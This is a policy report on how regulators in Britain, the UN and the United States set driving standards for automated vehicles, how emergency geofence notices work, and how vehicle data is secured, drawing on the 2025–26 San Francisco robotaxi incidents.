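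## Common rules for how automated vehicles drive

A company can learn from a shared scene that its car would block a junction when the traffic signal fails, but not what every make of car should do there. A regulator that wants common behaviour can standardise four things.

| What the regulator fixes | Example | What companies still choose |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | Drive at least as safely as a careful and competent person | How to achieve it |
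| A formal driving model | Keep at least the gap that a formula gives | The software and sensors that keep the gap |
| Traffic rules as data | A digital order closes a street from 8 to 9 am | How the car finds and obeys the order |
| A joint manoeuvre | When two cars block each other, one reverses and the other waits | Very little, because both cars need the same procedure |

In 2026, British, American and United Nations regulators worked mostly on outcomes.

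### Britain's careful and competent driver

British criminal law already uses this imaginary driver. A person commits careless driving by falling below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the same standard the minimum for automated vehicles and also requires roads to be safer with them than without them. The Act leaves the detail to a Statement of Safety Principles, which the Transport Secretary must consider when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

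The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026) sets out ten draft safety principles. Under them, vehicles should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably and stay within the limits of their design. They should also avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any one group, so a fleet couldn't make up for hitting more cyclists by protecting its passengers better. The consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

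A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose careful drivers account for 90% of all miles and crash once per million miles, while everyone else crashes five times as often. The average is then 1.4 crashes per million miles, and an automated fleet that matched the careful drivers would crash 29% less often.

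Some respondents wanted a higher standard. The government replied that nobody had defined one, and that the behaviours respondents suggested were mostly ones they also expected of a careful and competent driver. It also feared that going beyond the international rules would delay vehicles that could already save lives.

The government also rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British fleets are too small to produce enough data, crash risk varies between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. A minister also has to decide whether to authorise vehicles before they are in service, so a collision count would come too late. These are good reasons not to use a number for authorisation, but they are weaker for the annual review of fleets already on the road, where a count would at least show whether the vehicles were as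 safe as promised.

The draft relies on behaviour that an assessor can observe. British officials have adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess human drivers. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch approval authority is considering a stricter definition of a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. *Behaviour taxonomy for automated driving system (ADS) applications*, from the British standards body BSI, gives developers and assessors a common vocabulary for such behaviours.

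The government reasons that vehicles that behave like careful drivers will together be as safe as careful drivers. This inference is reasonable for people, because someone who handles a busy roundabout well can probably also recognise a closed road, but it is less reliable for software. Waymo's cars drove millions of miles competently, yet three of them entered a construction closure. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should use places and circumstances like those in Britain, so Waymo could rely only to a limited extent on its record in Phoenix when applying to drive in London.

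### The United Nations rules

On 24 June, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in Geneva, adopted the global rules planned for 2026. It adopted matching rules under two treaties with different legal effects.

UN Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals. More than half of the 62 parties voted on the regulation, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect six months later unless more than a fifth of them object. That would take 13 objections, which is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

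Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 treaty whose parties include the United States, China and Canada. It doesn't provide for mutual recognition and isn't directly binding on anyone. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country is supposed to begin adopting some or all of it into national law, or explain in writing why it can't.

Both sets of rules require a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer supports this with an audited safety management system and a safety case. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) note in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that it must also be possible to disable the driving system remotely, and that the framework assumes a vehicle won't change its own driving by learning on the road. This assumption matters for any common standard, because an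 approval would mean little if each car could gradually start to drive differently.

The rules also forbid unreasonable disruption of traffic, since a car could otherwise meet a safety standard by hardly moving. Under a British proposal for the guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a car may still make others adjust their speed in normal interactions, such as joining from a slip road or waiting to turn across traffic.

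A manufacturer can largely choose how to show that its system is as good as a careful driver. It might compare the system with a mathematical model of such a driver, or assess a list of behaviours. The proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* favours neither approach. Two national authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same car, and under the 1958 treaty the more lenient authority's approval would count in the other country too.

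The drafting also needs work. In October, Britain gave the UN working group a list of requirements with no matching assessment and assessments with no matching requirement, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The group has begun a second phase of work to correct and extend the rules.

### The American search for a test

The United States voted for the global regulation but doesn't intend to adopt it as it stands. In *SAE ATS Keynote*, a July speech in San Diego, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called it a starting point that "isn't specific enough" for American standards. The objection follows from self-certification, because an American manufacturer has to be able to tell for itself whether its vehicle passes, while in Europe an official can judge whether a safety case is convincing. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, made the same argument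 to NHTSA in February, while asking that companies be free to choose how they reach the required result.

NHTSA has therefore started work on its own standard. In the planned rulemaking (RIN 2127-AM99), NHTSA would first ask the public how to assess the safety of automated driving, then identify "behavioral competencies" and a test for each. Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* reports that the work is still at the pre-rule stage, with no proposal imminent.

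The $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, an affiliate of SAE International, is meant to speed this up. It will run for three years, and Morrison wants the first competency standards within one. He told Bloomberg that officials aim to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (*US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, Claims Journal, 2026). Sidley doubts they will. The partnership runs until mid-2029, so the schedule depends on the first year's work being good enough to base the rule on.

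| | Britain | UN Regulation 185 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Careful and competent driver | Competent and careful driver | Set of competencies, not yet chosen |
| Main evidence | Behaviour judged against ten principles | Safety management system and safety case | Repeatable tests |
| Who decides | Transport Secretary | National approval authority | Manufacturer, with NHTSA checking afterwards |
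| Status in early December 2026 | Draft; consultation closed | Passed its vote; due in force in January 2027 | Pre-rule stage |

Repeatable tests are fairer to manufacturers than an official's judgement, but a car can pass them and still be unsafe. A car that fails to stop for a school bus once in 50 attempts would have an 82% chance of passing ten test runs in a row. A manufacturer that knows the position of the bus could also tune its software to that scene. NHTSA could publish a range of positions, speeds and lighting conditions and draw each test from it at random. Tuning software to the test would then be harder, but a manufacturer could no longer be completely sure of the result before certifying the car.

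### A formula for the following distance

A formal driving model is much more precise than a description of a good driver. In 2017 engineers at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule gives the smallest gap at which a car can follow another without hitting it from behind, provided that both behave within stated limits:

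d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max)

If the result is negative, d is zero.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum gap between the two cars | To be calculated |
| v_r | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| v_f | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Time the rear car takes to respond | 0.5 s or 1 s |
| a | Hardest the rear car might accelerate before it responds | 2 m/s² |
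| b_min | Least braking the rear car will then apply | 4 m/s² |
| b_max | Hardest the front car might brake | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, pessimistically assuming that it is speeding up. The third term is the distance it then needs to stop. The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance because the front car also moves forward as it brakes.

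With a response time of half a second, the gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The Highway Code's advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front also gives 40 metres at this speed. With a response time of one second, the gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25, or 56.5 metres.

The formula doesn't set the response time or the braking limits, which determine how many cars fit on the road. If every car is five metres long, travels at 20 metres a second and keeps exactly the minimum gap of d metres, one lane carries 3,600 × 20 / (d + 5) cars an hour.

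| ρ | b_min | Gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,170 |
| 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 40.4 m | 1,590 |
| 0.5 s | 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 2,670 |
| 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m | 4,040 |

A busy freeway lane carries roughly 2,000 cars an hour today. If every car were automated, the parameters in the first row would cut that by about 40%, while those in the third would raise it by a third. That increase depends on assuming that a following car can always brake at 6 m/s². If the road is wet and the car manages only 4 m/s², then in the worst case the formula allows for, it hits the stopped car in front at about 12 m/s (27 mph). Whoever sets the parameters therefore decides how much risk to accept in exchange for more traffic. A company might prefer short gaps because they would make its cars' trips quicker, while a safety agency might prefer long ones because nobody blames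 it for congestion.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model must include, such as how hard a car ahead might brake or how quickly a pedestrian might move, but it doesn't prescribe their values. A national authority could set the values itself or let companies choose them and require companies to publish their choices. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping in slow motorway traffic, is a precedent for setting them. It required a following gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h.

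Critics of RSS point out that its mathematical guarantee depends on the accuracy of its inputs. In 2019 Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and two colleagues examined what happens when brakes, tyres, slopes and road surfaces vary. Allowing for the worst combination could make a car too cautious to be of much use, and in some situations no gap would guarantee safety. On a busy road, other drivers will also pull into a 40-metre gap, and the car will have to drop back again.

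The formula also assumes that the car has correctly detected what is ahead. It would not have saved Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, where Uber's software detected her but could not predict her path, and it would not have kept Waymo's cars out of the closure near Burlingame. RSS mainly determines which vehicle broke the rules when two come too close. An investigator can use it to calculate from the logs whether a car kept its distance, but it would leave out too much as the main test of whether a vehicle is fit to drive.

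### Traffic law as data

Many traffic rules vary by place and time. In Britain, councils create them through traffic regulation orders, legal documents that set speed limits, ban turns, reserve bus lanes and close roads. Councils have traditionally written these orders as text with maps attached, and drivers learn of them from signs. A digital order records the same content in fields that software can read: the stretch of road as map coordinates, the restriction, its dates and hours, the vehicles it covers and the exemptions. The Department for Transport has built a central service to collect digital orders.

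Suppose a council closes a street beside a school to motor vehicles from 8.15 to 9.15 on school mornings, except for residents. The coordinates and hours are easy to encode, but the car also needs the school's calendar, which somebody has to update when snow closes the school. The exemption is harder to encode. A robotaxi bringing a resident home might count as a resident's vehicle, but it is less clear whether an empty one on its way to collect her does. A human taxi driver would guess, but a robotaxi company has to program an answer in advance. If each company chooses its own, their cars will treat the same street differently.

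Orders can also contradict each other. Roadworks might divert all traffic down a street where a permanent order bans lorries. An automated lorry would then have to break the ban, ignore the diversion or stop in the road. A computer could find many of these conflicts before an order takes effect by checking whether every type of vehicle still has a legal route. Finding them early may be the most immediate benefit of digital orders, and it would also help human lorry drivers.

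Where a conflict remains, the car needs an order of precedence. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which applies in most of Europe, already has one for people: a police officer's instructions override traffic lights, and traffic lights override priority signs. This order does not include databases. If the database gives a limit of 30 and the sign gives 20, a car can safely obey the lower figure and report the mismatch. But if one source closes the left lane and the other closes the right, stopping is the only cautious choice, so the authority would have to decide which source prevails.

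American rules differ more widely because states and cities write them. Most of the country lets drivers turn right at a red light unless a sign forbids it, but New York City lets them do so only where a sign allows it. An automated car therefore has to switch its default rule for junctions without a sign when it enters the city. NHTSA is taking comments until July 2027 on its new voluntary guidance, and has listed compliance with the laws of multiple jurisdictions as a possible chapter. A common format for these laws would let a car load the correct ones at the city boundary, although the laws themselves would still differ.

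Some laws cannot be written as data fields. Many American states require a speed that is "reasonable and prudent" for the conditions, whatever the posted limit. An authority could convert this requirement into a formula for fog and rain, but it would then be making new law. It would be better to digitise the rules that already have definite answers and leave the others to the outcome standard.

### Joint manoeuvres and the Überlingen collision

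Two cars can each drive competently and still get in each other's way. SAE International distinguishes four kinds of cooperation between vehicles: sharing their position, sharing what they intend to do, agreeing on a plan, and following an order. Aviation has decades of experience with the last and most demanding kind, because airliners follow orders when they are about to collide.

The system is called the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Each aircraft's equipment interrogates the radio transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until closest approach. If a collision looks possible, it first alerts the pilots to the traffic. Then, roughly 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, it instructs them to climb or descend. It also sends a message to the other aircraft's equipment, which must choose the opposite direction. If both choose the same direction simultaneously,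 the one with the higher transponder address reverses its choice. The pilots don't have to negotiate, and the system works without a controller on the ground.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a DHL cargo Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was covering two workstations, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system. When he noticed the danger, he told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, the planes' onboard collision avoidance system, TCAS, ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

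The two orders were complementary and would probably have separated the aircraft if both crews had obeyed. The Boeing's crew obeyed its order and descended. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who didn't know about the TCAS orders and repeated his instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. They collided about half a minute later, killing all 71 people on board.

German investigators found that the rules for pilots had been incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated TCAS as a supplement to air traffic control. A similar problem had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft seventeen months earlier, when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of a TCAS order to climb. About 100 people were hurt in the violent manoeuvre that avoided the collision.

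In November 2003 the UN aviation agency, ICAO, changed its procedures so that pilots must obey a TCAS order even if a controller tells them to do the opposite. Engineers also improved the software so that it reverses its orders more reliably when one aircraft does not comply. European rules required all the airliners they covered to have the new version by December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

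Cars need orders like these less often because a car, unlike an airliner, can usually stop. The most likely use is to resolve a deadlock, such as when two robotaxis from different companies meet on a street that parked cars have narrowed to one lane, and each waits for the other. A convention that the car going downhill reverses would solve this without radio, and human drivers could follow it too. On a level street, the cars might need to exchange messages and use a tie-break like the one in TCAS, which would work only if both companies had adopted the same procedure.

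Überlingen also shows why cars need a rule, set in advance, for which instruction to follow when two conflict. Another car or roadside equipment might signal a car to proceed while its own sensors detect a cyclist. The safest general rule is that a message can make a car more cautious but can't override its own decision to brake. Instructions at emergency scenes need separate rules, because a car that puts its own decisions first there may block an ambulance.

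### One fault in every vehicle

One objection to a national rule is that a mistake in it would reach every fleet at once. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that any rule for unlit traffic signals has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. If ten firms of equal size each write their own rule and the flaws are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one rule is flawed, but only about three chances in a million that more than half are. If all ten firms use one national rule, there is a 5% chance that every car has the flaw. The expected share of flawed cars is 5% either way, but the simultaneous failure would do more harm because a fire engine can drive around one blocked junction much more easily than around all of them.

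In practice, companies' mistakes are correlated. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program, each written separately by a different person, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Programmers tend to find the same things difficult. Automated driving companies may also come to share components. As Fischer notes, Nvidia has released a family of open-source driving models, and a flaw in a popular model could affect several fleets even if no regulator set common driving rules.

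The American market isn't very diverse anyway. Waymo is so much larger than its competitors that one of its faults already affects most of the country's robotaxis. Earlier in 2026 it recalled thousands of vehicles after some drove through construction zones at speed. Regulators have begun to plan for failures across a whole fleet, and in October the European Commission proposed that the UN rules require an emergency recovery plan for them.

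Opponents also argue that common rules freeze progress, and experience with equipment rules supports this argument. American standards require brake pedals and windscreen wipers because they were written for vehicles with human drivers, and NHTSA is now working through eight rulemakings to adapt ten of those standards. The UN forum had to amend about 90 existing regulations for similar reasons. TCAS had a comparable problem. Aircraft had to use compatible logic, and an improvement could take more than a decade to reach them all.

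Supporters of common rules reply that a regulator can set the required outcome and let the software differ. For example, every American state requires drivers to stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so because of a fault in Waymo's software, and the shared rule didn't spread that fault to other companies' cars. Outcome standards also hold up better than equipment standards as technology changes. A requirement to stop within a certain distance still makes sense for a car without a brake pedal.

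The standard "drive like a careful and competent person" doesn't settle conventions, such as which of two robotaxis should reverse or in what order they should cross an unlit junction, because either answer is safe if everyone follows it. For these cases the authority has to choose one behaviour, just as governments choose which side of the road people drive on. The list is probably short, and keeping it short limits both the damage from a bad rule and the number of rules that can go out of date. The authority could test each new convention in one city before applying it nationally, and give it an expiry date.

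Changing a convention may become harder as the software changes. Some newer systems, called end-to-end, use a single AI model for everything from interpreting camera images to deciding how to drive. Japan told the UN working group in October that these systems' decisions are difficult to trace and their failures difficult to reproduce. An engineer can edit a hand-written rule for unlit signals in an afternoon, but a developer with an end-to-end system might have to retrain the model and then check that the rest of its driving hasn't got worse. The authority would need to allow time for that before enforcing a new convention.

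## Emergency orders to automated fleets

A fire crew may need robotaxis out of a street within minutes, but a company can take weeks to retrain its software for a new driving convention. Since 1 July 2026, emergency officials in California have been able to send companies a geofence notice, an instruction that automated vehicles must leave or avoid a defined area. A bill in Congress would extend this power nationwide. Much of the pressure for it came from San Francisco.

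### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and they stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions, about twice per car. These are Waymo's own figures, which the city's transport agency repeated to a state regulator in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on, which leaves up to 64 cases in which somebody had to retrieve it. (SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have counted stoppages as cars.)

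Many of the cars were waiting at dark signals for remote staff, and a backlog grows quickly once requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If staff could answer 300 requests an hour and 400 arrived, 200 cars would be waiting after two hours, and the last would wait another 40 minutes. The cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if a company's system treats each car separately.

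The same surge delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. The city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another was in the way when firefighters arrived at the burning substation.

A third case is the most relevant to geofence notices, because the city had already sent an early version of one. At 5.32 pm and again at 5.37, it messaged companies to avoid the area around a fire near Grant Avenue. A Waymo still blocked a fire department vehicle, and at 5.53 a dispatcher was on hold trying to get the Waymo moved.

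San Francisco did not blame Waymo for all of that day's problems. Most of the extra 911 calls were unrelated to robotaxis, and the city could not fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. It counted 42 robotaxi incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but believes the true number is higher because staff were too busy to record them all.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) promised software updates that would tell cars about regional outages, so they could cross dark signals more decisively. At a city hearing in March, the company apologised and said it had given its hotline staff more training and begun ranking problems by urgency. It would not say how many remote staff it had per car or when it would have more. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot judge whether the hotline could handle another outage. The San Francisco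 fleet has since grown from about 1,000 cars to over 1,200.

### The July fireworks and NHTSA's letter

More than 100,000 people went to San Francisco's waterfront for the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some drivers spent over three hours stuck behind robotaxis on the way home, according to Entrepreneur. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos were stranded in and around the Presidio, a large park, and that some ran out of power and had to be towed. More than 30 got stuck in the only parking area for the show.

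The Next Web (2026) reported that Waymo blamed severe congestion and unplanned road closures, and said some cars had run out of charge while idling. Waymo was not the only cause, as Barmann (2026) notes in *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* that more people came than expected, many in their own cars. Uber's letter blaming Waymo should also be read with some caution, since the two companies compete for riders in the city.

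Four days later, NHTSA (2026) sent its letter to developers of driverless vehicles. The agency had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison, the agency's administrator, called these failures a "functional insufficiency" rather than rare "edge cases", which suggests that NHTSA could treat them as a safety defect. The letter gives no incident count, so it doesn't show whether incidents are becoming more frequent per mile or only more numerous as fleets grow.

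The letter and the San Francisco jams involve two different problems. A car that drives past flares into a fire scene has failed to detect the scene or respond to it. A geofence notice could keep that car away, but it does much less for a car that is already stuck.

### How a geofence notice works

Under California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), a fire department that wants to send notices to robotaxi companies during emergencies, such as a burst gas main, should tell each company beforehand. The company then has 30 business days to explain how to send them. If San Francisco had asked on 1 July, the first day the law applied, Waymo would have had until mid-August to reply, well after the Fourth of July fireworks.

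A dispatcher, police officer, firefighter or paramedic can issue the notice to the company. They identify the area by address, junction or map coordinates and set an initial duration based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency.

The company has to decide whether the notice is genuine, but the law doesn't specify how. It allows any "commonly available communication methods", which could include an ordinary email. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' permit rules, requires companies to certify that their vehicles have defences against false control commands. Those defences might not stop a forged notice, because a company that believed it would pass it on to its cars as a real command.

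Within two minutes of receiving the notice, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Cars outside the area reroute, and cars inside drive out if they can. The restriction ends when it expires, unless an official extends it.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to clearing the street. In two minutes a car can travel about a kilometre at 20 mph but only 160 metres at walking pace, and a car waiting for remote help may not move at all. The department originally proposed a stronger rule, struck out in California DMV (2026), that would have banned automated vehicles from the area until the agency that sent the notice let them return. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that commenters objected because this went further than the law.

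The department's public announcement still seemed to describe the stronger version. *DMV updates AV rules to improve accountability, first responder coordination* (Awan, 2026) reported the announcement as saying that cars inside the zone must exit, no others may enter, and violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension. A company that sent the instruction on time but couldn't get its cars out could reasonably argue that it had complied. It would be unfair to punish a company for a car trapped in traffic, but fire crews shouldn't expect an empty street after two minutes.

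### The federal bill

Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, announced the U.S. House of Representatives' draft *AV Emergency Response Coordination Act* (2026) on 28 July. The table compares the draft with California's law.

| | California | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue a notice | Emergency response officials | First responders and any federal, state, tribal or local agency |
| Grounds | A sudden, unexpected emergency | An emergency, disaster or other safety hazard |
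| Duration | Set by the official, who can extend it | Up to 72 hours, but the issuer can renew it |
| Two-minute duty | Company directs its fleet within two minutes of receiving the notice | Fleet complies within two minutes of issue, or as a federal rule provides; cars may still drive out |
| Emergency hotline | Remote operator answers within 30 seconds | Company responds within 30 seconds |
| Checking the sender | Not specified | Left to a federal rule on the process |
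| Sanction | Permit restrictions or suspension | Civil penalties |

The legal grounds for an emergency order could determine whether a city can issue one at events like the July fireworks. A planned display is not sudden or unexpected, although the gridlock afterwards might be. The federal wording covers "other safety hazard", so a city could more confidently send a notice before the crowd arrived.

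The bill's timetable needs work. The Transportation Department would have 180 days to write the rule on how agencies send notices and companies receive them, but companies would have to start obeying notices at the same deadline. They would have no time to build a system that followed the rule, and if the rule were late, they would have to obey notices without one. The hotline is simpler and would be due after 90 days.

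The bill would also make each company give emergency crews a response guide and a short rescue sheet, with instructions for moving, disabling and towing its vehicles. These may be just as useful as a geofence notice, because in at least four of the December incidents, emergency crews moved the stalled cars themselves.

Fischer calls the bill the most comprehensive federal attempt so far to make companies coordinate with emergency crews. Like the SELF DRIVE Act, it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

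### What a national channel would add

Under California's law, every agency has to make arrangements with every company. With 500 agencies and ten companies, that is 5,000 arrangements. A national channel would need only 510 connections, one for each agency and one for each company. This would most help small fire departments, which may never have dealt with a robotaxi company but could find a driverless truck at a motorway crash.

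A shared channel could detect conflicting notices. If the police close the streets north of a car and the fire department closes those to the south, the car may have no permitted way out, and neither agency would necessarily know. The channel could also record when an agency sent each notice and when each fleet obeyed, which would give the authority evidence against a company that was slow to comply.

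In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency already runs a national platform that sends public warnings to mobile phones, television and radio. Local authorities apply to use it and receive a digital certificate, which the platform checks before it distributes their messages. They decide when to send an alert. A national road authority could run geofence notices in the same way, so a fire chief would not have to wait for approval from Washington.

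But a national channel would have solved little in December. San Francisco did send messages about the Grant Avenue fire, but nobody at Waymo moved the car in time. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car with no connection can't receive a notice from its company. California requires companies to monitor the connection through a redundant network and describe what their cars will do if it fails. In a disaster, the safest plan is probably for a disconnected car to park out of the way using its own sensors.

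Cities and emergency crews therefore want more than a better way to send messages. In *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), Conklin, a lobbyist for California's cities, pointed out in August that state law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene when a car caused an obstruction. The cities supported a state bill, SB 1246, that would set standards for remote operators and local technicians. NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) asked NHTSA to address crews' inability to move vehicles quickly from emergency scenes. In KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026), Sam Gebler, president of San Francisco's firefighters' union, described lines of cars in which the first one gets confused and the rest "turn into paperweights", and said the technology wasn't ready.

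Waymo emphasises cooperation, and by December 2025 it had trained more than 25,000 emergency workers. It says it successfully supported the NBA All-Star weekend and World Cup matches. Preparation may well work when the company knows the date in advance, though it evidently failed on 4 July. In San Francisco's experience, companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit decision. In June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to Waymo's hotline without getting an effective response, and the company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

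The city wants the state to require emergency plans that expand as each fleet grows, and joint exercises to test them. This is a sensible permit condition because even if calls to a hotline are answered within 30 seconds on a normal day, the hotline could still fail in an earthquake, and an exercise could reveal that beforehand.

### Wrong and forged orders

A national channel lets one bad message affect many fleets. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent a warning of an incoming ballistic missile to phones across the state. The message went through the national platform with valid credentials, so checking the sender couldn't have stopped it. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to phones, partly because it had no cancellation message ready.

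Forged orders are also a realistic risk. In 2013, hackers broke into the emergency alert equipment of several American television stations and broadcast a warning that the dead were rising from their graves. Some stations had never changed the factory passwords. A forged geofence notice would be harder for the public to recognise, because people would see only that the robotaxis had left.

The two-minute limit leaves a company little time to call the sender to check, so most of the protection has to be in place beforehand. The channel could limit each agency to its own territory, so that someone with a stolen password from a San Francisco fire department couldn't clear the streets of Phoenix. It could also require a second official to approve any notice covering more than, say, a square mile. The sender should also be able to cancel any notice with one click.

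### Evacuation routes

San Francisco worries that stalled robotaxis could block the roads people need to escape a fire or earthquake. A badly planned geofence notice could cause the same problem. If one lane through a traffic signal carries 800 cars an hour, 200 robotaxis leaving by that lane would fill it for 15 minutes while residents were trying to get out. Ordering the cars to park off the main roads might be better. Waymo did something similar in December, when it told its cars to pull over and then returned them to its depots in waves.

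Some people would also need to escape by robotaxi. Neither California's law nor the federal bill specifies what should happen to a passenger already inside the zone or to someone without a car waiting there for a ride. An evacuation notice should therefore be able to include which roads to keep clear and whether cars may still enter to collect people.

### Closed airspace and protests

The FAA has long had a similar power over aircraft. It can close part of the airspace by publishing a temporary flight restriction to pilots. Local officials can request one, but the FAA decides. On 11 September 2001 it ordered all civilian aircraft over the United States to land, and controllers guided about 4,500 to the ground in roughly two and a half hours. The controllers could speak to the pilots, and the pilots could divert to other airports. A robotaxi company can also direct its whole fleet, but its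 cars share the road with human drivers who do not receive the order.

National approval hasn't always prevented abuse. During the protests in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014, the FAA agreed to a police request, made on safety grounds, to restrict 37 square miles of airspace. Recordings later obtained by the Associated Press showed that local authorities had privately admitted the purpose was to keep news helicopters away.

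Police could also use a geofence notice to make a demonstration harder to reach or leave. They can already close streets, but everyone can see a closure, while a geofence notice affects only automated vehicles and needs no sign or barrier. The effect would be small while most people have other ways to travel, but it would increase as the fleets grow. California offers some protection by requiring a sudden emergency. The federal bill offers less because it allows notices on broader grounds, and the issuing agency could keep renewing a notice by deciding for itself that the hazard continued.

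Neither text requires agencies to publish their notices. The authority could publish each one, with its area, duration, reason and issuing agency, as soon as that would not endanger anyone. It could also let a local official act alone for the first few hours but require approval from outside the agency for any extension. A fire crew could still act immediately, but a police department that wanted to keep robotaxis away from a three-day protest would have to justify that to someone outside the department.

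## Privacy and security of vehicle data

The privacy risk of a national system depends on the kind of data. Publishing geofence notices would tell the public about officials' actions, but most other data would let officials track the public, including where people drove, who rode in a robotaxi and who walked past one.

| Data | Who receives it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Position messages that cars broadcast | Anyone nearby with a suitable radio | A stranger can follow a car |
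| Crash and trip records | The regulator, and anyone who later gains access | Someone can match a nameless record to a person |
| Camera footage | The robotaxi company, and sometimes the police | Cameras record passers-by who never agreed to it |

### How cars sign messages without a name

A car with a V2X radio broadcasts its position, speed and direction up to ten times a second. The messages are unencrypted so that every nearby car can read them, but the car signs each one so that receivers can reject fakes. If it always signed with the same credential, anyone within about 300 metres could recognise it. The American system therefore gives each car many pseudonym certificates, short-lived digital credentials that prove a message is genuine without naming the vehicle. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the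 design.

Before a car first uses its radio, an enrolment authority gives it a long-term certificate that identifies it. The car never broadcasts this certificate and uses it only to request pseudonym certificates. A registration authority checks the request, shuffles it with requests from other cars and passes it on. A pseudonym authority then signs the new certificates and encrypts them so that only the car can open them. The registration authority knows which car made the request but can't read the certificates, and the pseudonym authority can't tell which car they are for. Separate organisations are supposed to run these bodies, so at least two would have to collude to track anyone.

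Each car gets at least 20 certificates a week, or about 300 billion a year for 300 million vehicles. An earlier trial gave every certificate its own five-minute slot, which required 105,120 certificates per car per year. More than 95% of them would have expired unused while the car was parked. Making 20 certificates valid at once wastes far fewer, but a hacker who controls one car could make it appear to be 20 cars.

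Cars that receive implausible messages can report the sender to a misbehaviour authority. To revoke the sender's certificates, this authority needs help from the pseudonym and registration authorities and from two "linkage" authorities, each of which supplies a secret number called a seed. It then publishes the two seeds in a revocation list. Other cars can use them to calculate a value in each of the revoked car's current and future certificates, and so recognise and ignore its messages. A one-way function produces each week's seed from the previous week's, so nobody can work backwards to identify the car's earlier trips. But if the revoked car keeps transmitting, anyone with the list can track it.

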